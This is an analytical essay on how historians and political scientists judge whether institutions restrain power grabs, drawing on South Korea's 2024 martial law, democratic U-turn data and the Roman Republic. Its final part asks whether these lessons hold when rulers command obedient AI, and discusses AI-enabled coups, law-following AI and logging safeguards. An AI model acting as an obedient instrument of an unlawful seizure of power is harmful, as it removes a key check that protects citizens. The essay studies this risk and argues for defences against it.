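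Besides choosing a date, a researcher has to decide what to compare the result with, since a ruler might have given up without resistance. Restraint can also be partial, as when a president stays in office but doesn't get the new powers he wanted. It can involve great loss of life, as when Allied armies ended Hitler's rule in a war that killed tens of millions of people. When several groups oppose a ruler, or he blunders, it may be unclear whether the institution that gets the credit made any difference.

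### Testing claims about what would have happened

The claim that a court restrained a president is partly a claim about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the court had ruled differently. James Fearon argued in 1991 that researchers can support a claim about what caused an event in two ways, either by finding real cases in which the supposed cause was absent or by arguing about an imaginary one. People who explain a single event usually do the latter, often without saying so, and Fearon wanted them to state the counterfactual and defend it.

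Cotenability, a condition from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, requires an imagined change to be compatible with everything else the argument takes for granted. The claim that South Korea's parliament would have let President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law stand in 2024 if his own party had held the majority probably fails this test. It assumes that Yoon would still have declared martial law, but he did so largely because the opposition controlled parliament and was fighting him over budgets and appointments. With a friendly majority, he would probably have had no reason to declare it.

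Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin included cotenability among six standards in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The others are to:

- state exactly what changes and what would follow
- alter as few well-established historical facts as possible, which they call the minimal-rewrite rule
- connect the change to its result by principles that fit well-established theory
- make sure those principles also fit well-established statistical patterns
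- draw out further implications that someone can check against the real world.

The last standard makes a counterfactual testable. For example, if soldiers would have stormed a parliament on a clear order, their messages and later testimony should show that they were waiting for one.

Jack Levy, who has written several guides to counterfactual analysis, stresses that calling something necessary for an outcome implies that the outcome would not have occurred without it. He also wants researchers to ask whether later events would have led to the same outcome anyway. A story also becomes less likely with each uncertain step it needs. If it needs five steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 33 percent chance of being right.

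### South Korea's six hours of martial law

Yoon announced martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, reports that special forces moved to shut down the National Assembly and raid the election commission. They secured the commission's buildings but reached the Assembly late. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself rushing there and called on citizens to defend it. Many came and physically confronted the soldiers, who never got into the main hall. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 lawmakers, including some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to comply if a majority of all members demands it, and Yoon rescinded the order six hours after giving it.

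South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol was still in office, and a first motion to impeach him failed on 7 December because nearly all of his party's lawmakers refused to vote. A second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and suspended him from office. His security guards blocked one attempt to arrest him before investigators detained him in January. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him, and Lee Jae-myung won the election to replace him.

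The criminal trials are still going on. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and he appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first of his cases to reach it, for denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In September the Seoul High Court acquitted him of perjury. In the latest ruling, on 4 December 2026, the same court cut his sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. It found that he had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, 2026, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*).

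None of these rulings helped stop him in 2024, but they affect how to classify the case, because a president who tries to provoke a hostile neighbour as a pretext is unlikely to have been bluffing. They may also deter a later president, though nobody will be able to observe that directly.

### Which parts were necessary?

Lawmakers needed 151 votes to end martial law and had 190. If 40 of them had failed to get into the building, the motion would have fallen one vote short. A fairly small change in events could have kept that many out, since the lawmakers got in only because the troops arrived late. An officer in the Capital Defence Command later testified that he had held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. If the helicopters had landed on time, the vote might well have failed.

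It's harder to say what would have happened next. Yoon would have faced a large crowd outside an empty parliament and doubts within the army. Lawmakers might have met elsewhere in the morning. So the vote was probably necessary for martial law to end within six hours, but martial law might have failed without it.

The crowd's effect is difficult to separate from the vote's, since lawmakers and citizens were responding to the same news. To imagine the lawmakers arriving without the crowd, we need something that would have kept only the crowd away. A blizzard was plausible, since Seoul had had its heaviest November snowfall on record the week before, but it would have delayed the helicopters too.

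The soldiers' reluctance to use force is the factor most likely to have been necessary, since neither the crowd nor the lawmakers could have stopped troops who were willing to shoot. But the army did not refuse as an institution. GIGA reports that some soldiers disobeyed or stalled, while significant parts of the deployed units complied with unlawful orders. In *Lessons from self-inflicted blows to democracy in South Korea and the U.S* (Kuhn, 2025), the political scientist Kang Won-taek offers one explanation for the reluctance. He says soldiers were deeply ashamed that troops had killed around 200 civilians in the city of Gwangju in May 1980 while crushing pro-democracy protests. If he is right, imagining that the whole force obeyed means changing decades of history, while imagining that one more commander obeyed requires very little change.

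The impeachment removed Yoon from command of the armed forces, though it was not needed to end martial law. The vote was also closer than the one on the night of martial law. If five of the lawmakers who supported impeachment had opposed it, Yoon would have kept his powers. When the case reached the Constitutional Court, three of its nine seats were vacant and removal required six votes, so a single dissent could have saved him. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the vacancies, and the Assembly impeached him as well. His successor appointed two more judges. Levy's question about later events matters here because the opposition had promised to keep bringing impeachment motions until one passed. A failed vote on 14 December might only have delayed Yoon's suspension.

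The minimal-rewrite rule tends to favour causes close to the event. It is much easier to imagine a helicopter arriving 40 minutes earlier than to imagine South Korea without its long tradition of protest, so an argument from small changes will focus mostly on details like the helicopter's timing. Comparing South Korea with countries that lack such a tradition is a better way to study deeper causes. Such comparison between cases is Fearon's other way of supporting a causal claim.

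### Near misses, luck and credit

GIGA concludes that a less amateurish attempt might have allowed Yoon to establish an elected dictatorship. One simple improvement would have been to put troops around the Assembly before going on television. But preparing more units would have meant telling more officers, so the plan might have leaked, and some opposition lawmakers had suspected since July that he was planning martial law.

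Yoon's opponents were also lucky that North Korea did not answer the drones with an attack. If it had, Yoon could have declared martial law during a real emergency, and soldiers and lawmakers might have hesitated to oppose him. Kim Jong Un's government therefore contributed to restraining Yoon, but an account of South Korea's institutions would normally leave it out.

There may be no answer to how much of the credit each group deserves. If the vote and the soldiers' reluctance were both necessary, removing either one would have changed the whole outcome. By that test, each deserves 100 percent of the credit, which makes a total of 200 percent.

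It is more useful to ask whether the same factor would help next time. The constitutional rule on ending martial law will still exist, and citizens will probably still be willing to protest, but a helicopter delay may not recur. Even so, the line between lasting safeguards and luck is blurred, because the delay apparently happened when an officer insisted on procedure. The more such procedures an army has, the more chances there are for a lucky delay to hinder a coup.

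The political scientist Aurel Croissant gives the institutions less credit. On his account, they failed on 3 December and then recovered. He told Kuhn that if they had held, Yoon could not have declared martial law even for a few hours, and that South Korean democracy is strong in reacting to crises but "very weak in preventing" them. Parliament can demand an end to martial law but cannot veto it.

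In a count of attempts to seize power, Yoon's should still be scored as a success for restraint, since he tried and other people stopped him. But scoring it 1 treats it the same as an attempt that never had a chance. A researcher could instead estimate how often restraint would succeed if events were replayed from the same starting point, and score the case at perhaps 0.7. That number would be a judgement. The researcher would also have to raise the scores of failures that came close to succeeding, because lowering only the scores of lucky successes would make restraint look weaker than it is. Weimar, for example, might deserve more than 0, since President Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932 before giving in the following January.

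### Success by what date?

In June 1980 Gwangju would have counted as a plain failure. The protesters had lost, and the general behind the crackdown, Chun Doo-hwan, soon became president. By 2024 the memory of the killings had apparently helped to stop another president, and an opposition leader told parliament that May 1980 had saved December 2024. That doesn't make Gwangju a success, because almost any defeat would have some good consequence if judged late enough. A researcher therefore needs to choose the date for judging a case before looking at what followed.

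In 2015, Sri Lankan voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa in favour of Maithripala Sirisena, who had promised to limit presidential power. Three years later, Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and gave the job to Rajapaksa. That move failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency in 2019. The 2015 election would count as a success if judged after two years, but after five it would look like an interruption in the Rajapaksa family's hold on power.

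### How many recoveries last?

The same problem underlies a dispute about democratic decline. In the V-Dem data, a U-turn is a decline in democracy followed closely by a linked recovery. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) required the decline and the recovery each to be at least 0.10 on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, and the recovery to begin within five years of the end of the decline. They call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, since most countries hold an election in that time. They counted 98 recoveries among 204 finished declines from 1900 to 2022, or 48 percent.

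The published version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), adds a year of data and puts the share of episodes that became U-turns at 52 percent since 1900 and 73 percent over the last 30 years. The first figure is 102 of 198 episodes, according to slides by Nord (2025). On these figures, opponents of a leader who undermines democracy seem to have a good chance of undoing the damage.

Bianchi and colleagues reached a much gloomier conclusion from the earlier version of these data. They looked only at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back, and asked whether the recovered level of democracy lasted five years. They write that in nearly 90 percent of these recoveries since 1994, it did not.

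The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. V-Dem counts a U-turn once a country has recovered, even if it soon declines again. Argentina had three between 1950 and 1974, each after the previous recovery had collapsed, and a still more repressive dictatorship took over in 1976. V-Dem's U-turns also include countries that were never democracies. Bianchi and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the country returns to roughly its earlier level of democracy, and 36 of the 68 U-turns they count began and ended outside democracy. A U-turn also doesn't show who was responsible for the recovery. The Netherlands has one for 1940–49, when its recovery owed more to the Allied armies than to Dutch courts.

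Even among declines that began in democracies, the success rate in V-Dem's figures depends heavily on how success is defined. *U-turns*, a V-Dem policy brief from January 2025, reports that democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 such declines since 1994 with a known outcome, which gives a success rate of 16 percent if success means avoiding breakdown. If restoring democracy after a breakdown is the test instead, the rate is 42 percent of all such declines, including unfinished ones.

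Bianchi and colleagues give case counts that don't match their percentages, and the error is most likely in the counts. They report 19 recoveries before 1994, of which 81.8 percent lasted, and 21 afterwards, of which two (10.5 percent) lasted. No whole number out of 19 gives 81.8 percent, and two out of 21 is 9.5 percent. The percentages do fit 9 of 11 and 2 of 19, which would make 30 cases altogether. That is the size of the database mentioned elsewhere in the article, and also the number of U-turns left when the 38 that ended outside democracy are removed from the total of 68.

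According to a footnote, five of the recoveries after 1994 ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. The headline figure seems to count them as failures.

| Recoveries since 1994 | Lasted five years | Did not last |
|---|---|---|
| 19, as the percentages imply | 2 | 89% |
| 21, as the text says | 2 | 90% |
| 14, leaving five unfinished cases out of the 19 | 2 | 86% |
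| 16, leaving five unfinished cases out of the 21 | 2 | 88% |
| 19, if all five unfinished cases last | 7 | 63% |
| 21, if all five unfinished cases last | 7 | 67% |

The unfinished cases therefore matter more than the mistake in the counts, which matters little. Still, most of the recoveries failed the test whichever of these assumptions is used.

The test is strict, however. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, which is half the drop that V-Dem requires for an episode of decline. A democracy that slips from 0.80 to 0.74 would fail, although most people might notice little change. Bianchi and colleagues also seem to leave out recoveries that ended well above the old level of democracy. And they don't say how often democracies with no recent breakdown lose 0.05 in five years, so we can't tell from the figure whether recovered democracies are unusually fragile.

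Even Malawi and Mali, the two successes under the five-year test, would fail a six-year test, because both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Malawi has since recovered again, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which rates it an electoral democracy. Mali is under military rule.

### Unfinished cases

Recent cases distort both counts, probably in opposite directions. In V-Dem's method, a decline ends as soon as a country's score rises by 0.03 in a year. A country that settles into stable autocracy has to go five years without noticeable change before its decline counts as finished. Quick reversals therefore tend to enter the list of finished cases sooner than lasting defeats do, which makes reversal look more common. (A recovery that has not yet reached 0.10 pulls the other way, as in Slovenia and Bulgaria.)

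The earlier version of the study shows how much this could matter. Of the 46 declines that had finished since the mid-1990s, 32 (70 percent) were reversed. Another 40 were still going on. If none of those are reversed, the share falls to 37 percent (32 of 86), and if all are, it rises to 84 percent. Nord and colleagues suggested that about 28 of the 40 might be reversed if the trend continued, which assumes that the unfinished cases will resemble the finished ones.

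A recovery fails the five-year test as soon as it collapses within that period, but it can pass only after five years. One that ended in 2020 could have collapsed by 2022, when the data stop, but could not yet have lasted five years. Unfinished cases therefore make recoveries look less durable than they may turn out to be.

V-Dem still uses the U-turn category, but its 2026 report also tracks "Bell-turns", in which a country becomes more democratic and then declines within five years. In 14 of the 20 Bell-turns under way, the country was a democracy at some point, and only four of those countries still are. This partly answers the criticism, since a recovery that soon collapses can now also appear as a failure. The report also partly supports Bianchi and colleagues. V-Dem's brief had named the Maldives and Zambia as recent examples of democracies that bounced back, but by 2025 Zambia was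 an electoral autocracy again, although close enough to the line that V-Dem is unsure of the classification.

Anyone who calls a democratic recovery a failure because it ended after four years should say the same of a dictatorship that ended after four years. If most democratic recoveries are short, that is little evidence about restraint unless autocracies last longer. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein, 2026) uses data on 202 countries and finds that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after accounting for historical composition.

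### How long did Rome's constitution last?

Andy Hall uses the Roman constitution that Polybius praised as one example of divided power. Romans dated their Republic to 509 BC, and in 27 BC the Senate gave Augustus the name and powers that made one-man rule permanent. The Republic therefore lasted 482 years by the Romans' dating, about twice as long as the United States Constitution has so far. But Polybius was writing in about 150 BC, and how successful his example looks depends on how long afterwards someone judges it.

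| Year | Years after Polybius wrote | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 133 BC | about 17 | Senators and their followers beat the tribune Tiberius Gracchus to death |
| 88 BC | about 62 | Sulla marched a Roman army on Rome |
| 44 BC | about 106 | Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and senators killed him |
| 27 BC | about 123 | Augustus took lasting control while the old offices continued |

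Someone in 140 BC could reasonably have called the Roman constitution a success, but someone who fled Sulla's soldiers in the 80s BC would have been less sure. The date it ended is also debatable, because the consuls, Senate and assemblies all survived under Augustus. It lasted for centuries more if restraint only requires that the offices exist, but had ended by 27 BC at the latest if they must be able to stop the most powerful man in Rome.

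The fall of the Roman Republic would not have much surprised Polybius, who believed that every constitution decays and that dividing power only slows the process. He expected success to make Romans greedy for office, and expected those seeking it to flatter the people until mob rule followed. In his theory, mob rule ends when the people find a new master.

A constitution can also last a long time despite a serious risk of failure. Suppose it faces one major attempt to overthrow it in each generation and has a 90 percent chance of defeating each one. It will probably look secure in any one generation, but its chance of surviving ten attempts in a row is only about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). A single successful attempt may be enough to end restraint for good. After Augustus, emperors ruled for about five centuries in the west and much longer in the east, and the Roman Republic never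 came back.

The Roman Republic easily meets Hall's principle that institutions should outlast individuals, because it survived changes of consul for more than four centuries. It would not count as a case of successful restraint if success required that restraint never break down permanently.

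## Do the lessons hold for people who command obedient AI?

Everyone in the historical record who tried to seize or keep power, from Sulla to Yoon, needed people who would carry out orders. Someone who commands obedient AI might need far fewer of them. Past confrontations could therefore be a poor guide to future ones, even if historians had found them all and scored each one correctly.

The land walls of Constantinople show the difference between biased records and changed conditions. For about a thousand years no army broke through them by force, and lost records don't explain that reputation, since chroniclers would hardly have overlooked the city's fall. Then Ottoman cannon breached the walls in 1453. A scholar who had corrected the list of sieges for every bias would still have overrated the walls unless he also asked what had changed. He could have learned this from Normandy, where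 French guns had helped drive the English from walled towns three years earlier. There is no similar evidence of how institutions fare against a ruler with an army of obedient AI.

### When a finding carries over

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may apply a result from one population to another, a property they call transportability. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment at each age. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result may be wrong for them. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, a researcher can reweight the results:

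**effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)**

The formula needs a Los Angeles result for every age found in New York. If the Los Angeles trial enrolled nobody over 80, reweighting cannot supply the result for that group.

The difference that matters for restraint is how much a ruler depends on human cooperation. Suppose a historian has a fair sample of 100 attempted power grabs. In 80, the ruler needed many people's help, and opponents stopped 32, or 40 percent. In the other 20, he needed only a few people, and opponents stopped two, or 10 percent. The overall rate is 34 percent. If half of future rulers will need only a few people, the historian can weight the two groups equally and get 25 percent.

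Now suppose that half of future rulers will need almost nobody, and that the rest divide equally between the two older types. The older types contribute 12.5 percentage points to the overall success rate. The historian has no cases of the new type, so restraint's success rate against it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, which puts the overall rate anywhere from 12.5 to 62.5 percent. The fall from 40 to 10 percent may well continue, so that restraint would almost never work against the new type, but that prediction comes from a theory about why dependence matters, not from the data.

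Dependence is also hard to measure. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect of its own. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, people with the same score will differ in age between the two cities, and matching them by score will mislead. The number of soldiers and officials a ruler employs has the same weakness as a measure of dependence. A king with few officials in 1700 was usually weak because he couldn't collect his taxes, but a president with few officials might be very strong if AI collected them.

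A third example involves a factor that the treatment itself changes. If strong courts would stop a president from replacing his soldiers with machines, then the courts are part of the reason he depends on people. A researcher studying the effect of courts would have to weight the results by how dependent rulers would be with such courts in place.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and mark each part that might work differently in the two populations. Leaving a part unmarked means claiming that it works the same way in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a test for whether a given diagram allows results from one population to be applied to the other. If every part is marked, nothing carries over. This applies to pessimists as well as optimists, because someone who argues that AI changes everything can no longer cite Stalin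 as a warning.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer listing threats to a generalisation, which looks prudent, to stating the assumptions that would justify it, which invites criticism. The same could be said of debates about AI and history. (History is also harder to transfer than a trial, since nobody assigned past rulers to strong or weak courts at random.)

### Rulers who need fewer people

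Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could put rulers in a position no past ruler has been in. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers. This dependence spreads power across society, whether or not the ruler wants it to. AI that could do all of these people's work, and that answered to one person or a small group, would remove this constraint.

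Soldiers could no longer stop an unlawful order by refusing it, and strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could later discard the allies who had helped him, because he would not need them either. He might also stay in power indefinitely by having AI pursue his aims far into the future. If one country were far ahead of the rest in AI, whoever seized power there might dominate the world.

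The argument applies only if AI surpasses human experts in the relevant fields. The claim that people could no longer restrain a leader by refusing to cooperate also depends on armies and governments having widely adopted such AI. Forethought expects strong pressure for these systems to follow the law and ethical norms, and does not assume that they would be loyal to a leader by default. But it fears that leaders would resist this pressure and that a war or other emergency would weaken scrutiny. It also thinks that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them begins early.

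One of its premises is that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. The famous refusals are a selected sample, so this premise needs the same scrutiny as the optimists' examples. If refusal rarely stopped rulers, they would gain less by making it impossible.

The best support comes from Chin and Wright's list of self-coups by elected leaders. They found that most of the failures collapsed when military and party leaders deserted. Suppose nine of the 46 attempts failed and desertion was necessary in five of those. Without desertion, and with nothing to take its place, opponents would have stopped only four of the 46, or 9 percent instead of 20. This assumes the same number of attempts, but leaders who knew that nobody could desert them would probably try more often, so the number of successful self-coups could rise much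 more than it would from the change in the rate alone.

### Which restraints would still work?

Past restraints worked in different ways, and AI would not affect them all equally.

| Restraint | How it worked | What could weaken it | What could preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to serve | Soldiers, officials or workers did not carry out orders | AI does their work | Tasks that still need people |
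| Control of money | Parliaments withheld taxes | Rulers live on income from AI | Outside suppliers of chips and power |
| Courts | Officials obeyed rulings against the ruler | AI obeys the ruler instead | AI puts the law first |
| Elections | Voters removed leaders, and officials counted honestly | Loyal AI replaces election staff | Independent people run the count |
| Rival elites | Allies deserted, or rivals fought back | The ruler doesn't need allies | Rivals have comparable AI |

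Refusal to serve is the check most vulnerable to obedient AI. In Seoul in 2024, the rest of the resistance depended most on the soldiers' reluctance to use force, and an obedient machine would have used force if ordered to.

Courts and parliaments have usually relied on refusal too. A court has no troops, so its ruling matters only if officials obey the judges over the president. A parliament that withheld a tax needed collectors to refuse to gather it. The safeguards in the five rows are therefore less independent than they look. If each had a 30 percent chance of stopping a power grab, at least one would work 83 percent of the time if they were independent, but only 30 percent of the time if they all succeeded or failed together.

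Control of money might survive in another form, as control of the chips and electricity that AI runs on. Forethought suggests that a government able to raise enormous sums by taxing AI projects would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, much as the Spanish crown could ignore its parliaments once it had silver. But the suppliers of chips and electricity can threaten to cut off such a government. A few large suppliers could act together more easily than millions of taxpayers, though a ruler could also buy them off or take them over more easily.

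Elections help because voters can remove a president before he replaces his army with AI. But AI that improved the odds of staying in power would tempt more leaders like Jerry Rawlings to try, since he left only because he expected an attempt to stay would fail. The head of an AI company doesn't face elections.

Rival elites can restrain a ruler by withdrawing their support or by opposing him with forces of their own. James II faced both in 1688, when John Churchill deserted him and William of Orange invaded. With obedient AI, James could have managed without Churchill, but he would still have had to fight William. Hall's principle of divided power therefore seems more likely to hold if each party controls something the ruler cannot replace, including its own AI, than if the parties hold separate offices but depend on the same AI systems.

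### Oil, foreign troops and slave soldiers

Past rulers who needed their subjects less than most rulers did are the closest historical comparison to people who command obedient AI. Some had oil income. Others hired or borrowed soldiers who had no ties to the population and might be more willing to fire on it.

The evidence about oil is disputed, as Waldner and Smith's work on the Gulf monarchies shows, and rulers with oil never stopped needing people altogether. The Shah of Iran had one of the largest oil incomes in the world. His oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, exports stopped by the end of the year, and he left the country in January 1979. Instead of many taxpayers, he had come to depend on a much smaller workforce that could stop his income within weeks.

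Rulers who are kept in power by foreign troops depend on the government that sends them rather than on their own people. In June 1953 Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in East Germany and saved its government. In the autumn of 1989 more than 300,000 Soviet troops were still in the country, but Moscow kept them in their barracks, and the government fell. The East German leaders were hardly more dependent on their own people in 1989 than in 1953, but Moscow had changed its mind about using troops to protect them.

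Bought soldiers can become a danger themselves. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, built his army around slave soldiers from abroad, the Mamluks. In 1250, a few months after he died, they killed his son and went on to rule Egypt for more than two and a half centuries.

These stories are well known partly because the arrangement failed, so they are weak evidence that rulers can never escape dependence. Foreign guards who served a dynasty quietly for generations get less attention. In Bahrain, where the monarchy recruits many of its police abroad, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces during mass protests in March 2011. The government cleared the protesters from the streets, and the same family still rules. A proper estimate of how often such arrangements fail would need a full list of rulers with foreign troops or oil income.

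Even a complete list of precedents would cover only rulers who needed other people, such as a few thousand workers, a foreign patron or a corps of guards, all of whom could change their minds. These precedents are quite informative if the principal of an obedient AI still needs engineers and chip suppliers, and they suggest watching those groups closely. They are much less informative about the case that matters most, a principal who needs nobody.

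### Why human dependence may last

AI could also help the people who restrain powerful actors. It could search an archive as large as the Guatemalan police's for the names of the disappeared, or help a legislature with a few dozen staff check every contract a ministry signs. But medal recommendations helped expose the Guatemalan police, and nobody would need to write those for AI. Comparable evidence would exist only if someone had required the AI systems to keep logs and had put those logs out of the ruler's reach. Forethought recommends this kind of logging, with AI-assisted review by several people.

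It also recommends sharing powerful AI with legislators, auditors and other independent groups. It argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep that group in check. The danger comes from one group having much better AI than anyone else. The number of actors with comparable systems is therefore one of the more useful things to measure, and unlike "unassailable" power, it can be measured before the outcome is known.

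Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect slower change. They think AI will transform society and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will be felt only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

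They also see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. In one of their evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote. Much of governing is open-ended, so officials may be harder to replace than programmers. If so, the historical record of restraint will remain relevant for longer.

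However, the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe are largely people: regulators who ask for evidence, professions that defend their standards, and organisations that are slow to change their habits. These are among the people whose cooperation a ruler might want to do without. A hospital has little reason to override them, but a president who wants a loyal army has a strong one, and he may have the authority to do it. AI could also replace a palace guard within two years even if it takes 30 to spread through the whole economy.

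Slow change also has a drawback. Opponents can rally around the public date of a term-limit amendment, but they have no such date when a leader replaces officials with AI a few offices at a time to save money. Kapoor and colleagues describe AI adoption in general and do not discuss coups, so their view bears on how much time institutions have but doesn't settle whether they will use it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

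Another response is to make the AI refuse illegal orders. In 2025 the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to its principal within those laws but would refuse to break them. They call agents without such limits "AI henchmen". Barak's suggestion that government AI should put the constitution first is similar.

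The proposal would make up for some of the refusals lost when automation replaces people. O'Keefe and colleagues think it especially useful in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued afterwards. The proposal would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents, although current law imposes them only on humans and the organisations they run.

Earlier writers on law-following AI mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that nobody can reduce a trained system's behaviour to fixed rules, so comparing it with software that makes an illegal act impossible is misleading. This is a sound warning against expecting guarantees. But human soldiers aren't guaranteed to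 refuse unlawful orders either, and an AI that refused most of them would still be a considerable obstacle.

A more serious difficulty is that many power grabs are legal, as when a president amends the constitution to stay in office. A law-following AI might refuse to help him harass his opponents, but it would have no grounds to refuse to draft the amendment. If the judges sided with him, an AI that deferred to the courts would help him too. Law-following AI would guard much better against self-coups, which are illegal by definition.

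Even then, the AI would have to recognise in time that the order was illegal. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a national emergency. When President Yoon declared it on the night of 3 December 2024, an AI in the army would have had to decide within minutes whether there was an emergency, while the Constitutional Court did not remove him until four months later.

Forethought considers several ways to settle such doubts and finds problems with each. If AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people would gain enormous power. If it always deferred to a court, the judges could seize power themselves, whereas today an army would probably ignore a court that claimed to be the government. If it relied on its own reading of the text, someone might find a loophole. Forethought advises testing the rules against a very large number of strange cases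 before relying on them.

The law may also have gaps when applied to AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. A law written to let a police officer watch a public square might also permit a machine to watch every square in the country.

The proposal still needs institutions to keep the AI law-following by inspecting it and controlling changes to it, because a principal who can retrain it without anyone's permission can remove its refusal to break the law. The proposal's advantage is that these institutions could do much of their work while the principal still depends on other people, instead of having to stop an army that no longer needs people.

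### Could the worst failure appear in the evidence?

Every failure of restraint in the record was local, and most have ended. The lack of a worldwide, permanent failure could mean that such failures are very unlikely, or it could be another effect of selection, if nobody would be left to record one.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make an argument of the second kind about natural disasters that could wipe out humanity. Suppose a supervolcano had a 50 percent chance of erupting in some past period, and people had a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. In 50 of every 100 possible histories there is no eruption, in five there is one and people survive, and in the other 45 nobody is left to look. Survivors find an eruption in only five of their 55 histories, or about 9 percent. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, the true chance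 exceeds the share that survivors see by a factor of

**(1 − P + PQ) / Q**

Here the factor is 5.5. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say people should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. Survivors may see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out.

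An example with 11 periods shows how. In it, the chance of an eruption in each period is either high, at one in two, or low, at one in 11, and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. They are about 281 times as likely to survive all 11 periods at the low rate. But survivors are about four times as likely to find that there was exactly one eruption if the rate is high, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, survival and a finding of exactly one eruption favour the low rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio someone would get by treating the eruptions as ordinary coin flips and ignoring the danger of extinction.

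Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would survive any eruption on Earth. She and a survivor on Earth know the same facts about the volcano, so he thinks they should reach the same estimate, even though the survivor could not have seen a fatal eruption. Thomas acknowledges that this depends on a contested view of how people should reason from their own existence. A forum post, *against anthropic shadow*, also concludes that the simple historical estimate is probably all right, while allowing that the argument may overlook something.

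Thomas's case seems stronger, but restraint does not depend much on who is right. People would survive a worldwide dictatorship, and many of them would know they were living in one. If Q is 1, the formula gives a factor of 1, which means no correction. In this respect, everyone alive is like the observer on Mars. Since people would notice a worldwide dictatorship and don't see one, they can safely conclude that none has happened.

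A weaker filter could still operate, because people can publish frank studies of restraint only where restraint has not completely failed. When failures are local, foreigners can write about them, as Soviet and East European diplomats did about Kim Il Sung's purge. Under a worldwide dictatorship there would be no foreigners, and perhaps nobody who could publish such a study. But Thomas's reply applies here too, because the existence of free historians is evidence that such failures have been rare so far.

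A more serious problem is that history contains almost no test cases. None of the elected leaders on Chin and Wright's list established a permanent world government, but none of them had any means of doing so, so their failure to do it is no reassurance about leaders who command obedient AI. Ćirković and colleagues similarly say that deep history is generally a poor source of statistics on dangers that humans create.

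Permanence is also difficult to observe because historians can only say how long a regime has lasted so far. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and research cannot show whether its rule is permanent. In the past, a ruler's death often ended rule that institutions could not end. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after Francisco Franco died in office. Studies of restraint rarely count death as a limit, since no institution causes it. But if AI kept carrying out a ruler's instructions after he died, this limit, which has applied to every past ruler, would be much weaker.
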